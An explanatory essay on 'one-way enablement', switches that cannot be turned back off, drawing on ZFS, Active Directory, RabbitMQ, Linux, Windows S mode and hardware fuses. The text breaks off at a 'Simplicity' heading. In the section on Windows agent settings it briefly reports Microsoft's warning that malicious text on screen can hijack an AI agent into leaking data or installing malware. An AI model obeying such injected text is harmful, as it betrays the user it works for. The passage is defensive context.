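# One-way enablement: shipping a risky capability switched off, with no way to switch it off again after use

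## What is one-way enablement?

One-way enablement means shipping a system with a capability disabled and letting a person with the right authority enable it, after which nobody can disable it. Most software switches, by contrast, can be turned off again. Developers commonly put a new feature behind a feature toggle, a variable in the code that turns the feature on or off while the program runs. Operators use some of these toggles as kill switches to shut down a feature that is causing trouble.

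S mode in Windows is an everyday example. Some computers come in this mode, which lets the owner install applications only from Microsoft's own store. Leaving S mode is free and takes a few clicks, but Microsoft's *Switching out of S mode in Windows* warns that the step is one-way. The ability to install software from any source is therefore disabled at first, and once the owner enables it, it stays enabled. Microsoft's *About Windows 11 in S mode* gives security and performance as the reasons for the restriction. The instructions for leaving S mode don't say why the step is final, so any explanation of that is inference.

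"One-way enablement" is a descriptive name, not an established term. The best-documented cases come from infrastructure software (the ZFS file system, Microsoft's Active Directory, the message broker RabbitMQ), where designers are usually concerned with keeping data and versions compatible, not with danger. Whether the same design helps when the capability is risky has to be argued separately.

### Three states and a missing transition

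One-way enablement can be described as a state machine, which is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the moves between them. It needs three conditions. A capability is disabled when the system does not allow it, enabled when the system allows it but nobody has used it yet, and active when somebody has used it and the system depends on it.

ZFS has these same three states, and they show why "enabled" and "active" need separate names. FreeBSD's *zpool features* defines a feature as enabled when an administrator has marked it as enabled but the on-disk format has not yet changed. Software that lacks the feature can still open the storage pool at that stage. The format may change at any time afterward, which makes the feature active.

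A compact notation for such rules appears in a change to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, by Borkmann, in *bpf*: the current state, an arrow, and the set of states that may follow. Applied to one-way enablement it gives:

- disabled → {disabled, enabled}
- enabled → {enabled, active}
- active → {active}, or in some designs {active, enabled}

"Disabled" appears on the right-hand side only in the first line, so a system that leaves that state cannot return to it. The last line includes an option because some ZFS features can return from active to enabled. The system then no longer depends on the feature, but the permission remains in place.

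An administrator must deliberately move a feature from disabled to enabled, but it may then become active through ordinary use, without any further decision. An administrator who enables a feature "just to have it available" has therefore already made the last decision that the design offers. The rules also forbid switching off a feature that is enabled but not active, even though it has changed nothing yet and switching it off would break nothing. Dependence on the feature explains why a designer would block the way back from active, but it does not by itself explain blocking the way back from enabled.

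### Reversible switches, defaults and restricting locks

A reversible switch is a setting that people can turn on and off repeatedly. Linux has one for the automatic loading of kernel modules, which are pieces of code, such as device drivers, that an administrator can add to a running kernel. In a comment on his own post, Cook (2009), a Linux developer, explains that people can turn automatic loading off by pointing the setting at a program that does nothing, and turn it back on by restoring the old value.

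A vendor's assurance that a capability is off by default doesn't establish whether the customer can switch it off again after turning it on. Copilot Actions, a Windows feature in which an AI agent carries out tasks on a user's computer, is both off by default and fully reversible. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), it stays disabled until the user turns on a setting called "Experimental agentic features". Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) gives the steps for turning that setting off again.

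A restricting lock is the reverse of one-way enablement, because an administrator can remove a permission but cannot restore it. For example, the Linux setting `modules_disabled` starts at 0, which permits module loading. Once an administrator sets it to 1, nobody can load or unload modules or change the value back, according to Sysctl Explorer's *modules_disabled*. Ubuntu's *Kernel protections* explains that blocking modules is meant to keep intruders from installing kernel rootkits, malicious code that runs inside the kernel. Cook described the lock as an additional layer of protection rather than a cure-all.

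An intruder who has gained an administrator's powers can flip any reversible switch the administrator could, but cannot undo such a lock. Linux offers both kinds of "off" in the setting that controls whether ordinary users may load eBPF programs (small programs that run inside the kernel). Writing 1 turns that permission off until the machine restarts, while writing 2 turns it off and, as Sysctl Explorer's *unprivileged_bpf_disabled* explains, lets an administrator change the setting later. Borkmann's change, which lets a kernel ship with the permission off from the start, uses the value 2, so an administrator can still turn the permission on or lock it off until the next restart.

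Permanently enabling a feature counts as one-way enablement only if the feature widens what the system can do. A manual can obscure this by using "enable" for a restriction. For example, the computer maker Raspberry Pi lets customers enable "signed boot" on one of its boards, after which they cannot switch it off. Signed boot is a restriction because it makes the board start only software that carries a valid signature.

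### Physical, logical and practical irreversibility

"Cannot be switched off" covers obstacles of very different strength.

The strongest form of one-way enablement is physical. Many chips contain microscopic fuses, each storing one bit, which the chip can blow by driving a current through a deliberately weak trace. Raspberry Pi (2023) describes the version on its single-board computers as one-time programmable memory, with 59 rows of 32 bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In the older models, one of these bits enables the board to start from a USB drive or over a network. To set it, the owner adds a line to a configuration file and starts the board once from a memory card. The board then has the capability permanently. On the 3A+ model, blowing this fuse also removes a different way of starting the board.

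Phone makers use fuses too, mostly to restrict. Samsung Knox's *Hardware-Backed Security* describes fuses that record the oldest version of the startup software a phone will accept, so that nobody can reinstall an older version with known holes. Another fuse, the Knox Warranty Bit, blows when the phone starts with an unsigned kernel or with a critical security feature turned off. The owner may be able to use the phone after a factory reset, but Samsung Pay and work profiles stay blocked, and data tied to that device becomes unreadable. Samsung says this is to prevent a compromised phone from passing as a clean one later. The fuse permanently records the event, but the owner can still go back to approved software. A designer can therefore keep lasting evidence that somebody enabled a risky capability without making the capability itself permanent.

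Logical irreversibility is weaker. The hardware doesn't prevent returning to the earlier state, but the software has no command for it. The Linux settings and the ZFS features are examples. Someone who can rewrite the software could in principle add such a command, so this grade is only as strong as the designer's control over the code that runs.

Practical irreversibility means that a way back exists but is too burdensome for most people to take. Leaving S mode belongs in this grade, despite the flat wording on Microsoft's consumer pages. For Windows 10, Microsoft's *Switch to Windows 10 Pro or Enterprise from S mode* names one route back, a "bare-metal recovery", which restores the computer to its factory state even if that means wiping the drive. An ordinary reset is not enough, because a device that left S mode through the store stays out of it. An IT department that keeps its files on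 a server may lose an afternoon to a wipe, but a household with ten years of photographs on the drive and no backup would reasonably call the switch irreversible.

### Irreversible within what boundary?

A switch is therefore irreversible only relative to some boundary. No action inside the boundary can restore the earlier state, but an action outside it usually can, even if the only option is to destroy the system and start again.

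| Switch | What it withstands | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Linux module lock | Any command to the running kernel | A restart |
| Leaving S mode (Windows 10) | An ordinary reset | A bare-metal recovery |
| Raspberry Pi USB start-up bit | Reinstalling all software | Replacing the board |
| Knox Warranty Bit | A factory reset | Replacing the hardware |

The first row is the weakest, and administrators often want more from it. ATO Pathways' *Disable loading and unloading of kernel modules* tells them to also write the setting into a configuration file, so that the system reapplies the lock at every start. But this is an ordinary file, and an intruder who can edit it and restart the machine can lift the lock, facing only a delay and some risk of being noticed. Some boundaries also have a deliberate exception. According to OpenBSD's *securelevel*, once an OpenBSD system is running normally,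 only init, the process that starts all the others, can lower the security level.

A claim of irreversibility therefore means little unless it specifies a boundary, such as "until restart", "for the life of this installation" or "for the life of this chip". The capability must also exist only within that boundary. Replacing a Raspberry Pi board removes its ability to start from USB, because that ability exists only in the board. But if an AI model has open weights, meaning that anyone can copy and run its learned parameters, no reset by the developer affects the copies. Even a complete reset restores only the switch. If a program copied confidential files while the capability was on, the reset doesn't undo the leak.

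### Who holds the switch, and who lives with it

The switch holder is whoever has the authority to enable the capability, such as the administrator of an office computer with five other users. An affected user is anyone exposed to the enabled capability, whether or not they have a say in enabling it. Scope is the set of users, machines or accounts that one use of the switch covers.

As Microsoft described the Windows setting for AI agents in December 2025, only an administrator can enable it, and enabling it covers every account on the device. Turning it off also takes an administrator, according to ElevenForum's *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*. On the office computer, one person therefore decides for all six, and the other five can't refuse or reverse the decision.

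Microsoft warns that malicious text in a document or on screen can override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. An agent can request access to six folders in a user's profile, including Documents and Desktop. In newer preview builds, Windows asks for consent first, and a settings page lets people choose "Never allow" for a particular agent. That option is a use control, a separate and reversible setting that keeps an enabled capability from being used. The control is limited because agents can also open any folder that all signed-in users can open, such as the computer's public folders. A colleague who has never started an agent but saves a spreadsheet there is therefore also an affected user.

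The agent setting is reversible, so if one of the five complains, the administrator can turn it off. If the setting were one-way, an administrator who agreed with the complaint could act on it only by wiping the machine. The problem grows when one decision covers many machines. Microsoft's management tools let an organisation take any number of computers out of S mode in one operation. They also let it block employees from leaving S mode on their own, which makes the IT department the switch holder instead of the person using the computer.

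### The puzzle

Safety engineers usually want an off switch, because they expect to learn new things after launch. They tend to ask for reasons to make a setting permanent, even when permanence would tighten a system. In May 2017 the developer Djalal Harouni proposed a Linux setting for automatic module loading whose strictest value, once chosen, could not be changed. In the discussion archived in Openwall's *modules* (2017), a developer writing as Solar Designer asked why it needed to be permanent. Another, Andy Lutomirski, thought permanence was unnecessary there and wanted a normal yes/no setting, with permanence reserved for an option that blocks modules altogether. Cook (2017), in *modules*, replied that `modules_disabled` already did this.

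Those developers were arguing about a lock that limits what an intruder can use. One-way enablement instead makes the exposure permanent. An intruder who gets hold of the switch, or an administrator in a hurry, can enable the capability for everyone in scope, and it stays enabled even if somebody finds a serious flaw a month later. Any safety gain from removing the off switch would have to come from people acting more carefully before a step they cannot take back, or from what others can rely on once they know that nobody will reverse it.

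## How do existing software systems build a switch that cannot be turned back?

ZFS, Active Directory and RabbitMQ all use one-way enablement, but they differ in when the change becomes final and how much an administrator would have to destroy or rebuild to undo it.

### ZFS: permission first, changes later

ZFS is a file system, the software that organises files on a disk. It combines several disks into a storage pool, which administrators divide into datasets, for example one for each project. They can also move the disks to another machine and import the pool there, which means opening it for use. That machine may run older software, so administrators need to know whether it can read what the first machine wrote.

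ZFS originally described its disk format with a single version number, which went up to 28. Named features have since replaced the numbers, and Debian's copy of the ZFS manual defines a pool's format as the set of features active on it. An administrator enables a feature by setting a property on the pool or by running `zpool upgrade`. Enabling a feature also enables any others it depends on, so one command can make several permanent changes. For example, enabling encryption also enables `bookmarks`, `bookmark_v2` and `extensible_dataset`.

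Once a feature becomes active, software that lacks it can no longer write to the pool. It may still read the pool if the feature is "read-only compatible", which means the new structures on disk don't interfere with reading.

Whether a feature can return from active to enabled depends on what it writes to the disks.

| Feature | What it adds to the pool | When it becomes active | When it returns to enabled |
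|---|---|---|---|
| `async_destroy` | Background clean-up after someone destroys a file system | When the clean-up starts | When the clean-up ends |
| `encryption` | Encrypted datasets | When someone creates an encrypted dataset | When no encrypted dataset remains |
| `large_blocks` | Blocks larger than 128 KB | When a dataset first contains a file with such a block | When no file system remains that ever had a record size above 128 KB |
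| `embedded_data` | Small pieces of data inside block pointers | Immediately | Never |
| `device_removal` | The ability to take disks out of the pool | When someone first removes a disk or disk group | Never |

Encrypted data stays inside encrypted datasets. When an administrator destroys the last of these datasets, nothing in the pool needs the feature any longer, and the feature returns to the enabled state.

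Large blocks also disappear with the file systems that contain them, but under a stricter rule. The administrator has to destroy every file system that ever had a record size above 128 KB, even if the files with large blocks have already been deleted. A team that tried a larger record size on its main file system for one afternoon and saved one big file would have to copy everything elsewhere and destroy the original file system.

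The `embedded_data` feature has no such boundary. ZFS normally finds a block of data through a block pointer, which records where the block is. When a block's contents compress to 112 bytes or less, this feature stores them in the pointer itself, which saves the space of a separate block. Software without the feature would presumably read the contents as an address. The ZFS manual doesn't explain why the feature never returns from active to enabled, but it is probably because these pointers can be anywhere in the pool, so no single dataset contains them all. Several other features, including `hole_birth`, which turned out to have bugs, also become active as soon as they are enabled and stay active, so the pool depends on them immediately.

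With `device_removal`, an administrator can remove a disk, or a group of disks that works as one unit, from a pool. ZFS first moves the data to the remaining disks. Existing pointers still refer to the old disk, so the pool keeps a map from old locations to new ones. A companion feature, `obsolete_counts`, marks the parts of this map that the pool no longer needs, which reduces the map's memory use over time. Even so, once used, neither feature returns to the enabled state.

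In general, a feature can return from active to enabled if its traces stay in something that an administrator can destroy separately. The `filesystem_limits` feature, which lets administrators cap the number of file systems and snapshots, doesn't fit this explanation well. It stays active permanently once somebody sets a limit, although a limit sounds at least as easy to remove as an encrypted dataset. The manual gives no reason for this, but perhaps nobody wrote the code to clean up.

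An administrator who wants a feature fully disabled needs a new pool. According to the manual, the pool format does not affect the ability to send file systems between pools, so an administrator with enough spare disks to hold the data can move it.

It is easier to decide beforehand which ZFS features to enable. The `compatibility` property controls which features ZFS enables when an administrator creates or upgrades a pool. According to GitLink's *zpool features.7*, "legacy" enables no features, and a file name enables only the features listed in that file. The value "off" removes the compatibility limits and enables all features, so an administrator who chooses it out of caution permanently enables every one.

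### Active Directory: one missing flag

Active Directory is Microsoft's directory of the user accounts, groups and computers in an organisation. Servers called domain controllers hold copies of it and pass changes to one another. A large organisation may have several domains, such as one for each subsidiary. Together, these domains make up a forest.

Microsoft has added optional features to the directory that change how domain controllers process its contents and exchange changes. Each feature has an object in the directory with a set of one-bit flags. According to Microsoft's *Optional Features*, some of these flags determine the scopes (a single server, a domain or the whole forest) in which administrators may enable the feature. Administrators cannot disable a feature once they have enabled it unless its designers have set another flag, `DISABLABLE_OPTIONAL_FEATURE`.

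When an administrator enables a feature, Active Directory adds it to a list attached to the chosen scope. Servers check this list to determine whether the feature is on. Another operation, `disableOptionalFeature`, can take a feature off the list, but it is blocked for any feature that doesn't have a particular bit set.

Active Directory's Recycle Bin, a feature for recovering deleted accounts and other objects, lacks the flag that would allow it to be disabled. Without the Recycle Bin, Active Directory strips a deleted account of most of its properties and keeps only a remnant, called a tombstone, for a limited time. With the Recycle Bin enabled, the deleted account keeps nearly all of its properties, including links to other objects, such as group memberships. An administrator who deletes the wrong employee's account can then restore it with the same memberships and access rights. According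 to Microsoft's *Recycle Bin Optional Feature*, Active Directory could not maintain these links for deleted objects under its ordinary rules. The feature therefore changes how domain controllers handle deletion and the protocol they use to copy data to one another.

This explains why the preparations involve the whole forest. The Recycle Bin is disabled by default, and before anyone can enable it, every domain controller in the forest must run Windows Server 2008 R2 or later, as Microsoft's *Active Directory Recycle Bin Step-by-Step Guide* explains. Microsoft's *Requirements for Active Directory Recycle Bin* gives the order of work for that version:

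1. Administrators update the schema, which defines the kinds of objects and properties that the directory can hold.
2. They make sure that all domain controllers run the required version of Windows Server.
3. They raise the forest's functional level, a setting that establishes the oldest server version the forest will support.

Administrators can enable the Recycle Bin only after they update the schema. Microsoft's *Tip* warns that this update is also irreversible once it starts.

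The final step takes one command or a few clicks. Petri's *How to Restore Deleted Items Using the Active Directory Recycle Bin* shows the warning box that appears when an administrator chooses the menu option. After the administrator clicks OK, the change spreads to all domain controllers, which can take an hour or more if the organisation's offices are far apart.

The Recycle Bin can be enabled only for the whole forest, so an administrator can't try it in one domain first. The instructions are less clear about who should make that decision. For Windows Server 2008 R2, Microsoft's *Step 1* specified membership in Enterprise Admins, or equivalent rights. The current guide, Microsoft's *Active Directory Recycle Bin*, specifies membership in the Domain Admins group "in the domain you want to enable" it, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that the decision covers only that domain.

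Enabling the Recycle Bin also immediately affects objects that have already been deleted. Administrators can restore only what they delete afterwards, and Petri warns that enabling it deletes all existing tombstones (the remnants of deleted objects) in the forest. Microsoft's specification describes the tombstones as turning into "recycled-objects", the last stage before final removal. Someone who deletes the wrong account and then enables the Recycle Bin to get it back may therefore lose the account's tombstone as well.

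Undoing the decision would require a full-forest recovery, according to Petri, who strongly advises against it. The organisation would have to rebuild the directory from backups that predate the decision, and lose or redo every change made since then to accounts, passwords and groups. Microsoft's original guide limited its warning to "this release" of Windows Server, so a later version might have added a way to disable the feature. The current guide still says that administrators cannot disable it.

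Microsoft built the Recycle Bin as a safeguard, so that organisations could recover from accidental deletions without restoring backups or restarting domain controllers. A capability that cannot be switched off again is therefore not necessarily risky, and an administrator learns from the warning box only that the step is final.

The Recycle Bin can't be turned off once enabled, but some of its effects can still be adjusted. Deleted objects stay recoverable for 180 days by default, and Microsoft's *Appendix A* explains that administrators can lengthen or shorten this period. They can also remove individual deleted objects by hand. This lets an organisation avoid keeping former employees' records for half a year.

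### RabbitMQ: conversion first, then the switch

RabbitMQ is a message broker, a program that passes messages between other programs. An online shop might use it to hold orders in a queue until the warehouse system is ready for them. Large installations run it on a cluster of several servers, called nodes, so that the service continues if one fails.

Operators usually upgrade a RabbitMQ cluster one node at a time to keep it running, so some nodes have the new version while others still have the old one. RabbitMQ's feature flags keep new behaviour disabled until all nodes can handle it. They are not feature toggles, despite the similar name. RabbitMQ's *Feature Flags* cautions operators not to use them as a form of configuration, and states that nobody can disable a flag once it is enabled.

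When an operator gives the command to enable a flag, the software goes through six steps:

1. It checks whether the flag is already enabled, and stops if so.
2. It checks whether the cluster supports the flag, and stops if not.
3. It marks the flag as `state_changing`. Components that depend on the flag usually have to wait until this state ends.
4. It enables any other flags that this one depends on, using the same procedure for each.
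5. It runs the flag's migration function, if there is one, to convert existing data such as the structure of a database.
6. If everything has succeeded, the flag becomes enabled. Otherwise it returns to disabled.

The step becomes final only after the conversion has worked. In the arrow notation used for ZFS, `state_changing` leads to {enabled, disabled}. After the operator's decision, this is the only state from which the flag can still return to disabled. The return may be incomplete. If the migration fails after the software has enabled another flag in step 4, the rule against disabling flags suggests that the other flag stays enabled.

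Components may have to wait until the migration finishes. RabbitMQ (2025) timed the move of a three-node cluster's metadata (its users, permissions and queue definitions) from an older database, Mnesia, to a newer one, Khepri. The move took 12.7 seconds with 1,000 queues that each had 100 routing rules, and 9.7 seconds with 100,000 simple queues.

### Why every node must support the flag

Nodes in a RabbitMQ cluster share a database and send each other messages in an agreed format. The developers add a flag when a change alters the database's structure, the message format or the functions that nodes call on one another. A node without the change could misread what the others send, or fail to answer them.

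RabbitMQ's *Simplifying rolling upgrades between minor versions with feature flags* (2019) demonstrates the rule with quorum queues, which keep copies of their messages on several nodes. In a two-node cluster where only node A has the new version, trying to create a quorum queue on A fails. After the operator upgrades node B and enables the flag, the same request succeeds.

The rule also applies to nodes that are offline when an operator enables a flag. If node B is offline then and its version doesn't support the flag, B can't rejoin the cluster when it starts again. The operator also can't add another node running the old version or downgrade the cluster to it.

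The cluster loses these options even if nobody uses the new feature. According to RabbitMQ's notice about version 3.11, enabling a flag doesn't force anyone to use its feature. An operator can enable `quorum_queue` and never create a quorum queue, but the flag still shuts out older nodes. By contrast, older software can open a ZFS pool until someone uses the new feature.

A one-way migration can succeed and still block a later upgrade. Vardhan (2024), in *Rabbitmq upgrade from 3.13.3 to 4.0.3 is failing*, reported enabling every available flag before an upgrade because the documentation told users to. One of them, `khepri_db`, moved the cluster to Khepri, which was still experimental in version 3.13, and version 4.0 could not start with data from the experimental version. Michal Kuratczyk of the RabbitMQ team replied that the cluster could not upgrade or return to Mnesia. He suggested exporting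 the definitions, emptying the queues, deleting the cluster and building a new one.

Another team member, Jean-Sébastien Pédron, acknowledged that the documentation was wrong, since operators needed to enable only the stable flags. By then, later releases of 3.13 had made the mistake harder to repeat by requiring an extra command-line option to enable an experimental flag and by showing warnings in the web interface.

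Leaving a flag disabled did not guarantee that users could return to the old version. Vardhan also tried upgrading to 4.0.3 with `khepri_db` disabled. The upgrade worked, but 3.13.3 failed to start when he tried to return to it. Pédron explained that RabbitMQ starts the Khepri software whether or not the flag is enabled, and that the two versions start it in incompatible ways. The team doesn't officially support downgrades.

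### From optional to mandatory

When an operator upgrades an existing RabbitMQ node, new feature flags stay disabled until someone enables them, but a node starting for the first time enables all stable flags automatically. A new cluster therefore starts with most of its one-way flags already enabled, and its operator may never have seen the list of them.

An operator can override this with an environment variable or a configuration setting, for example to add a newer node to an older cluster. The override applies only at the first start. RabbitMQ warns that it is safe only for enabling additional flags or repeating the current list, because the software can't disable an enabled flag. According to Broadcom's *Required Feature Flags when Upgrading RabbitMQ to 3.11 or 3.12*, a management tool for Kubernetes (a system for running programs on many servers) enables all available flags whenever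 a cluster starts.

Existing installations can't keep their flags disabled for ever either. Version 3.11.0 was the first to make some flags mandatory. It required five, including `quorum_queue`, and if any of them was disabled, the upgraded node stopped with an error. The RabbitMQ developers' stated reason was that while a flag is optional, they have to maintain and test both the old behaviour and the new, and the old code can get in the way of further changes.

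The developers made this failure harmless by having the node check its flags before it converted any data. The operator could then reinstall the previous version, enable the missing flags and try again. Before the next version, 3.12, Kuratczyk (2023) reminded users in *Action required* that the upgrade would fail unless they had enabled all existing flags. Mandatory flags still made upgrades more painful for people who didn't watch the state of their flags, as the RabbitMQ team acknowledged in a later proposal for improvements.

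In 2025 the developers described a remedy, a new category of flag called "Soft Required". The software enables such a flag automatically once every node in the cluster has the version that requires it. This avoids failed starts but takes the final decision away from operators.

RabbitMQ made the move from Mnesia to Khepri mandatory in stages. Khepri was experimental in version 3.13, fully supported but optional in 4.0, and the default for new clusters in 4.2. In version 4.3, RabbitMQ (2026) removed Mnesia. The developers recommend enabling `khepri_db` before the upgrade, but if an operator hasn't done so, the node migrates the metadata when it starts. Operators can therefore avoid the migration only by not upgrading.

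Some one-way changes have no switch. RabbitMQ 4.4.0, released in October 2026, introduced a new file format for stored messages. According to Releasebot's *RabbitMQ Release Notes* (2026), the software writes new files in this format automatically, and a node that contains such files can't return to version 4.3 or earlier. This differs from one-way enablement because nobody has to enable anything, but the operator is equally unable to go back.

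### The three designs compared

| | ZFS feature | Active Directory Recycle Bin | RabbitMQ feature flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enables it | The pool's administrator | A domain or enterprise administrator | The cluster's operator, or the software itself on new nodes and for "Soft Required" flags |
| Scope | One storage pool | The whole forest | Every node in the cluster |
| Point of no return | Enabling, for the permission; first use, for compatibility with older software | Enabling | The end of a successful migration |
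| Cost of reversal | Copying the data to a new pool | A full-forest recovery | Building a new cluster and moving definitions and messages to it |
| Reason the designers state | Features describe the disk format; no reason for the ban on disabling | None for the missing flag | Flags exist to allow gradual upgrades, and keeping old behaviour costs work |

RabbitMQ's procedure gives the best protection against a conversion that fails halfway, because it enables the flag only after the data has changed successfully. It can't protect against a conversion that succeeds but later turns out to be a mistake. Vardhan's cluster passed all of the software's checks, and the problem appeared only when he tried to upgrade.

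The harm from a mistake depends as much on the scope of the switch as on its mechanism. A ZFS administrator can create a small pool on a spare disk, enable a feature there and destroy the pool if the result is bad. The Recycle Bin can't be enabled for only part of a forest, so trying it out requires a separate test forest. RabbitMQ operators can likewise build a test cluster, as the developers recommended for Khepri.

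The designers say little about why a feature can't be switched off again. The ZFS manual and Microsoft's documentation describe what changes when an administrator enables a feature, but not why the administrator can't then disable it. RabbitMQ's developers explain why they want everyone to enable the flags, but not why operators can't disable them. Broadcom, which sells a commercial edition of RabbitMQ, says only that this restriction "is by design". None of them cites danger from the feature as a reason, and danger would make little sense as a reason for the Recycle Bin.

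## Why would a designer remove the way back?

The designers of ZFS, Active Directory and RabbitMQ say little about the missing off switch, so most of the possible reasons are inferences from how the features work, from experiments on decision-making or from theory. Five arguments are worth testing.

| Argument | Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Without the feature, data it has written becomes unreadable | The ZFS manual describes the change of format; the step from there to a ban on disabling is an inference |
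| Deliberation | People choose more carefully when a choice is final | An inference; none of these designers gives this reason |
| Accountability | Nobody can hide that the capability was on | Samsung, for a record of what a phone has run; an inference for the capability itself |
| Simplicity | Developers have fewer situations to test and prove safe | RabbitMQ's developers, for retiring old code; an inference for the ban on disabling |
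| Agreement | Machines that only ever learn "on" can't end up disagreeing | Computer scientists, for programs in general; an inference for switches |

An argument for one-way enablement has to show why the capability must stay on once it has been used. If a warning, a delay or a permanent record would serve the same purpose, a designer can use that instead and keep the off switch.

### Integrity: data that needs the feature

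Suppose a feature writes data that only software with the feature can read, and no tool can convert the data back. If an administrator removes the feature completely while files containing that data still exist and somebody needs them, those files become unreadable. A designer therefore has a good reason to forbid complete removal.

However, this argument only justifies keeping the ability to read what a feature has already written. A designer could still let administrators stop the feature from writing anything new. ZFS has roughly this kind of control for `hole_birth`, one of the features that stay active permanently. ZFS can send another machine only what changed between two snapshots, which are saved states of a file system. `hole_birth` records when holes, which are blocks filled with zeroes, were created, so that ZFS doesn't have to resend the old ones. According to the ZFS manual,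 bugs in this feature could leave the receiving machine with a snapshot that didn't match the original, without any error message.

Administrators couldn't respond by disabling `hole_birth`. Instead, the developers changed the sending command to stop relying on the recorded times by default, and a separate parameter governs this behaviour. This use control left the permanent disk format in place and dealt with the danger without making any data unreadable.

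A designer could also allow disabling once no data depends on the feature. ZFS already keeps track of this for features such as encryption. Once the last encrypted dataset is gone, the integrity argument gives no reason to refuse the last step back. The rule could be:

- enabled → {disabled, enabled, active}
- active → {active, enabled}

The software would also have to refuse to disable a feature while another enabled feature depends on it. This adds work for the developers but doesn't endanger anyone's data.

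Integrity is a much better reason for features such as `embedded_data`, which can affect blocks anywhere in the pool. To disable `embedded_data` safely, someone would have to write a tool that finds and rewrites every affected block.

The argument may also apply to leaving S mode in Windows, although Microsoft doesn't give this reason. An owner who has installed programs from outside Microsoft's store would presumably no longer be able to use them if the restriction came back. Here too, Windows could use a less drastic safeguard, such as listing those programs and asking the owner to remove them first.

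This argument does not depend on whether the capability is dangerous. A harmless compression method can meet all of its conditions, and a capability that leaves no special data behind meets none of them, however dangerous it is.

### Deliberation: whether finality makes people careful

According to the deliberation argument, irreversibility itself improves the decision. This works only if the switch holder knows beforehand that the step is final, thinks harder because of it, and makes better choices as a result.

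The first of these conditions often fails. A new RabbitMQ node enables all stable flags automatically, and a ZFS administrator who sets `compatibility` to "off" may not realise that this enables every feature. In such cases, the decision becomes final without anyone having deliberated about it.

The psychological evidence on the second condition is thin and partly points the other way. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, a 2016 review, notes that people generally expect to decide better when they can reverse the decision. In experiments, however, people who made reversible decisions were less satisfied and felt more regret than people who made irreversible ones. The difference in satisfaction doesn't show that people take more care over final decisions, since an administrator can be happy with a bad decision.

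The three studies in *Reversible decisions* (2013) suggest that the satisfaction comes from what people think of after deciding. After an irreversible decision, they more easily thought of the chosen option's good sides and the rejected option's bad sides. After a reversible decision, the pattern tended to be the opposite. This is awkward for anyone who wants finality as a safety measure, because an administrator who has just enabled a risky capability ought to be alert to its faults, and a final decision seems to draw attention away from them.

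Reversible decisions take up mental capacity. In one of the two experiments in *Keeping one's options open*, ideas related to a decision stayed more active in people's minds while they could still change it. In the other, reversibility reduced working memory capacity, the ability to briefly hold and use information. An administrator with a dozen reversible decisions might therefore have less attention for each.

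On the other hand, reversibility may make people more cautious. The five studies in *How decision reversibility affects motivation* generally supported the idea that reversible decisions strengthen people's concern with avoiding losses and mistakes ("prevention focus") more than their concern with making gains ("promotion focus"). If this carries over to software, someone who can switch a capability back off would watch for mistakes more closely than someone who can't.

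These studies mostly measure feelings, attention and motivation, not how thoroughly people examine their options before a final choice. Some older experiments came closer to measuring that. Participants read descriptions of problems and chose more or less analytic strategies for solving them, while the researchers varied whether the problem was important, the answer reversible and the participant personally accountable. Huffman studied a similar question at the University of Washington in *The Effect of Decision Task Characteristics on Decision Behavior* and reported that the results supported the model under test. But the model had several factors, so that support doesn't establish how much finality contributes, and picking a careful strategy on paper is easier than following one at work. The doctoral thesis *Having second thoughts* observed that very few studies had compared reversible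 and irreversible decisions.

Designers can ask for care more directly. A confirmation step, such as the warning box for the Active Directory Recycle Bin, makes the administrator stop for a moment. A waiting period gives more time. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) lists laws that impose one on gun purchases, abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption. These laws let people back out between choosing and acting, but they delay everyone equally, including people who had already thought the matter through.

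Grossmann tested whether people who set limits for others see a delay as a replacement for a firm limit. In the experiment, a player faces 25 boxes and earns $20 for each one opened, but one box chosen at random wipes out all the earnings. A player who opens *k* boxes earns 20*k* × (25 − *k*)/25 dollars on average. This average is highest, at $124.80, for 12 or 13 boxes, but a player who opens 13 has a 52% chance of earning nothing.

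Other participants, from a representative sample of the US population, acted as rule-makers. Each could cap the number of boxes that one player might open, under one of four arrangements:

- The player decided immediately.
- The player had to wait a day before deciding.
- The player decided immediately but could revise the decision the next day, before any box was opened.
- The rule-maker chose whether the player had to wait.

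Neither the delay nor the chance to revise changed the caps. The data were about twelve times as likely if extra time had no effect on the cap as if it had an effect. The rule-makers expected that more time would lead the average player to take less risk and come closer to the choice they considered right, but they still treated the waiting period as an addition to the cap. The experiment measured their rules and expectations, not whether a delay improves decisions, and only four players' games took place.

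The version with a revision period would suit software well. The administrator would choose today, and the system would carry out the change tomorrow unless somebody cancelled it. In the arrow notation, this adds a state:

- disabled → {disabled, pending}
- pending → {pending, disabled, enabled}

A designer can put a confirmation step and a delay in front of either a reversible switch or a one-way switch, so encouraging careful decisions doesn't require removing the off switch. Removing it adds only finality, and there is little evidence that finality makes people more careful.

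### Accountability: a permanent record of use

With an ordinary switch, "off" can mean that nobody has ever used the capability, or that somebody used it and then switched it off to hide the use. One-way enablement removes this ambiguity, because a capability that is off has never been enabled. This matters when other people need to know what happened and the person who controls the switch has a motive to hide it.

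Samsung solves the problem on its phones with a separate record, a fuse called the Knox Warranty Bit. The company has said the fuse's only purpose is to record that software outside Samsung's control has been on the device. The record remains even if the owner goes back to approved software.

Such a design has two parts, a reversible switch and a mark that can only be added. Together they allow three states:

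| Capability | Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Absent | Nobody has ever enabled it |
| On | Present | Somebody has enabled it |
| Off | Present | Somebody enabled it and later switched it off |

The fourth combination, on without a mark, must never occur, so the system has to make the mark before the capability starts. If the capability started first, a crash before the system made the mark could leave a use unrecorded.

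One-way enablement allows only the first two of these states. It rules out the third, the one an administrator who regrets the decision would want. The accountability argument does not justify this, because the evidence is the same whether or not the capability stays on. Accountability requires a record that cannot be erased, but the capability itself can remain reversible.

A permanent record can still have permanent consequences. Once the fuse is blown, Samsung blocks Samsung Pay and work profiles. In the United States, it may also refuse warranty service because of the blown fuse, although consumer law may limit this. Samsung chose these consequences, and another designer could keep the record but attach fewer penalties to it.

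A single bit also records very little. It contains no date, name or description of what ran, and once the fuse has blown, later episodes don't change it. One-way enablement has the same weakness, since a switch that is stuck on doesn't show who turned it on or how often anyone used the capability. An organisation that wants to hold an administrator responsible would need a log with names and times, stored where that administrator can't edit it.

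### Simplicity: fewer states to check

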